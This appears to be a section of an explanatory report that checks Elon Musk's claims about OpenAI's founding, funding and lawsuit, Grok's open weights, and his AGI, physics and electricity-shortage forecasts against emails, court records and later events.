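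Checking viral claims is also hard for other chatbots. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found in August that several models repeated false claims even after it had published corrections. The same month, however, Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that, in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They repeated the stories uncritically less often than search engines did.

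Renault and his colleagues also ran an experiment with about 1,600 Americans and found that fact-checks from a chatbot made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Telling participants that a fact-check came from Grok made Republicans and Democrats respond to it differently, but telling them it came from Perplexity did not.

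## Have his account of OpenAI and his forecasts proved accurate?

Since 2024, two lawsuits and several batches of published emails have made it possible to check most of what Musk told Fridman about OpenAI. His forecasts are easier to check because many of their dates have passed.

### Google and the founding of OpenAI

Musk says OpenAI grew out of his quarrel with Larry Page. By his account, Page "did not care about AI safety", at least at the time, and once called him a speciesist for being pro-human, meaning that he favoured his own species as a racist favours his own race. Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #400 (2023)* quotes the passage from the official transcript.

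The physicist Max Tegmark independently supports Musk's account of the insult. He heard Musk and Page argue at a party and wrote in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), years before Musk sued anyone over OpenAI, that Page did use the word. But Tegmark also described Page's considered view that digital life was the natural next step in evolution and would probably turn out well if people did not try to hold it back. So the two men disagreed about whether it would be bad for machines to succeed people, and Musk's summary leaves out Page's side.

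The emails confirm that OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give its technology to the world through a nonprofit and pay its staff what they would earn at a successful start-up. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", according to Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, which reproduces the exchange from the court record. Musk told Fridman that he was the prime mover, but this proposal came from Altman. Musk may have pressed the idea on him earlier.

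The size of Google's lead is harder to establish, and Musk's figures for its share of the world's AI talent look like guesses. He put it at about three-quarters in xAI's launch talk, according to Readwise, and at two-thirds in his DealBook interview that November (Rev, 2023).

Musk also told Fridman about a recruiting battle over Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, wanted him to stay, and Sutskever changed his mind several times before joining OpenAI. Emails from December 2015 fit this story. Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits very large counter-offers, and Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes and offered to phone anyone wavering. At DealBook, Musk agreed that the recruitment had ended his friendship with Page.

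### The money and the name

Musk said his early funding of OpenAI came to over $40 million, which is about right, but he did not provide all of the money. In March 2024 OpenAI put his total at less than $45 million and other donors' at more than $90 million. In January 2026 Musk's expert witness put his contribution at about $38 million, or roughly 60% of the early money. Musk had offered far more in November 2015, when he urged his co-founders to announce a $1 billion commitment and said he would cover whatever others did not give.

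He also said that he chose the name and that "open" stood for open source. OpenAI's December 2015 certificate of incorporation partly supports him on the meaning, because it committed the organisation to seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable".

The founders discussed that qualification within weeks. In January 2016 Musk received a link to a blog post by Scott Alexander, who later criticised xAI's safety plan. Alexander argued that publishing everything could put dangerous AI in the hands of careless people. Sutskever responded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk's whole reply was "Yup", as SFist's *OpenAI Publishes Old Emails From Musk Showing He Approved For-Profit Venture* (2024) reported.

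That reply weakens Musk's complaint that OpenAI broke a promise by closing its source, but does not refute it, because Sutskever had added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term. The exchange was also not about who should make money from OpenAI.

### The for-profit plan of 2017

By the summer of 2017, the founders had agreed that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed and that they should create a for-profit company. OpenAI wrote in a December 2024 timeline that Musk wanted majority equity in the company and full control of it. He had a public benefit corporation registered, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* adds that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and that he had previously suffered from not having full control.

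Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected in September 2017, writing to Musk that his terms gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. Musk answered that they should either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He wrote that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up.

A few months later, in February 2018, Musk tried another approach. He forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow" and called it "exactly right", according to The Independent's *OpenAI fight spills out into public as company releases emails*. He resigned as co-chair the same month. In December he told OpenAI to raise billions of dollars a year immediately or forget it. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns.

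OpenAI says Musk wanted a for-profit company and left when he could not run it. Musk says he kept giving money because his co-founders assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained, that if OpenAI became a for-profit three months later, then telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit would have been a lie. The documents favour OpenAI's claim that Musk did not object to profit as such, but they also favour Musk's claim that his co-founders were not candid with him.

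### "Closed source for maximum profit"

The first half of this phrase was fair when Musk used it in November 2023, because OpenAI had not released the weights of GPT-4 or even disclosed its size. The second half was an exaggeration. The company still capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and a nonprofit board controlled it. Eight days after the interview, that board fired Altman. But staff and investors got him reinstated within five days, so the board had less control in practice than it did formally.

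Musk misjudged why the board fired Altman. At DealBook, he guessed that OpenAI had created something dangerous and that this had alarmed Sutskever, a board member. But when Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, he attributed the firing to Altman's conduct, saying he had told the board that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying.

"Maximum profit" has since become a better description of OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with no cap on returns. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint its directors and held about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. Microsoft's stake is large, but it does not make OpenAI the "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft that Musk's 2024 complaint described, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

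### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June, and sued again in federal court in August. The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk argued that Altman and OpenAI had abandoned the founding mission for commercial gain, and he sought about $150 billion. OpenAI argued that a nonprofit could not have raised enough money to build advanced AI, and that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was there.

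The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises to Musk. An appeal court would have to set aside the finding on timing before any court could decide that.

The timing of Musk's federal suit was always a weak point. Legal time limits of this kind usually run from when a person knew, or should have known, about the harm, and Musk had written on Twitter in September 2020, almost four years before he filed, that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

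### How open is Grok?

xAI released the weights of its first model, Grok-1, on 17 March 2024, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. This was four and a half months after it announced the model, within the delay of about six months that Musk had suggested to Fridman.

xAI launched Grok-2 in August 2024 and published its weights in August 2025, twice the delay Musk had suggested. The licence forbids using the weights to train other models. Musk said at the time that Grok 3's weights would follow in about six months, which would have been a year after that model's launch. Also in August 2025, OpenAI released two models with open weights, its first open language models since 2019. So xAI has been more open than OpenAI, but by less than Musk's rhetoric implies.

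Neither company published its training data, so on Musk's own account of where the work lies, xAI has kept back the most valuable part.

### Dates for AGI

Musk gave Fridman no date for AGI, but he has given plenty elsewhere.

| Occasion | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| xAI launch talk, July 2023 | AGI in 2029, give or take a year | 2030 |
| DealBook Summit, November 2023 | AI that can write as good a novel as J.K. Rowling, discover new physics or invent new technology in less than three years | November 2026 |
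| Post on X, March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 |
| World Economic Forum in Davos, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, or in 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 |

The machine transcript of the launch talk has no speaker labels, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out* (2023) attributes the 2029 date to Musk. So does xAI's summary of the talk, which the forum post *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces.

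Musk's March 2024 forecast failed. At Davos he moved the same milestone to 2026 or 2027, in effect conceding the failure. This fits his remark to Fridman that he is "pathologically optimistic on schedule".

The DealBook forecast, whose deadline passed on 29 November 2026, has proved more accurate. The interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, reminded Musk that he was known for overstating how quickly things would happen. Musk then listed the novel, the physics and the technology and said "we're less than three years from that point", according to Rev's *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023). He joined the three with "or", so the forecast, read literally, required only one of them.

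AI had invented useful technology by May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. After people chose the problem and wrote the tests, AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

His forecast about the novel is harder to judge. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers to compare short passages by people and by AI. The writers preferred the AI's passages once the researchers had trained a model on the complete works of the author it was imitating. But those passages were at most 450 words long, and a novelist has to sustain plot and character over several hundred pages.

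If Musk meant that AI would be able to do all three, or would beat the best human at everything, his forecast was probably too early, but it was still closer than most of the field's. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

### New physics and the Riemann hypothesis

Musk also set two tests that do not depend on a date. In the Fridman interview, he asked for new physics. In the launch talk, he said nothing counts as AGI until it has solved at least one fundamental question, and asked where the solution to the Riemann hypothesis was. The launch-talk remark is almost certainly his, since Fox Business' *Musk tells Twitter users xAI will aim to solve mysteries* attributes the sentences on either side of it to him, and Hawley's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the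 Universe's Biggest Mysteries* credits him with the test.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved it in November 2026.

Whether a proof produced with a human partner passes Musk's test depends on who had the decisive ideas, because his complaint was that "the computer" had not solved even one such question. If Alpöge chose the problem, suggested approaches and checked the results, his role was like that of a good doctoral supervisor, whose student still gets credit for the theorem. If he supplied the central idea and Claude worked out the details, the proof would be strong evidence that AI is useful to mathematicians but weaker evidence that it equals them. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest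 maths problem of all time* (2026) credits Claude with solving the problem, which suggests that the proof passes.

It is less clear whether AI has discovered new physics. In February 2026 OpenAI and a group of physicists published a new formula for how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, can interact. The physicists had worked out the simplest cases by hand. GPT-5.2 found the general pattern, and another OpenAI model proved it. The formula is new physics in the sense that physicists had not known it, but it follows from an existing theory, and Musk had told Fridman that conclusions must be checked against the world. If he meant a new law of nature that experiments confirm, AI has not clearly passed his test.

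Musk framed both tests as things an AI must do before anyone can call it AGI. Passing them would not show that AGI had arrived, because the AI could still be worse than people at much other mental work. He was more willing to make broad claims about his own model. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 he called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously".

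### Chips, transformers and electricity

Musk told Fridman to expect a transformer shortage in about a year and an electricity shortage in about two years. He had made the same forecast in the launch talk four months earlier, so his predicted dates had already slipped by that much.

Musk was right that chips were already scarce in 2023. That September, the chairman of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips, said the company could meet only about 80% of demand for the advanced packaging those chips need, and that he expected the shortage to last another 18 months.

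The transformer shortage was real too, but it had started before he predicted it. The US government had already invoked emergency production powers over transformers in June 2022. The shortage then got worse, much as he expected. In August 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply that year would fall 30% short of demand for large power transformers and 10% short for the smaller ones that serve streets and buildings.

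His forecast of when electricity would run short was good. In November 2025, almost exactly two years after the interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was now a shortage of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than a shortage of chips. In December PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, held an auction to secure generating capacity for 2027–28. The auction fell 6,623 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target, even though prices hit the maximum allowed.

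Musk was wrong about the cause of rising electricity demand. He expected electric transport and heating to matter far more than AI at first, but PJM attributed nearly all the growth in its demand forecast for that auction to data centres.

The shortages also overlapped instead of coming in sequence. Memory chips and electricity both became very scarce in late 2025. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that chip production might later that year exceed the power available to run the chips, which implies that chips were still the tighter limit overall. His proposed solution is solar-powered data centres in orbit. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that whenever he sees the phrase "data centers in space", his first instinct is that someone is trolling him.
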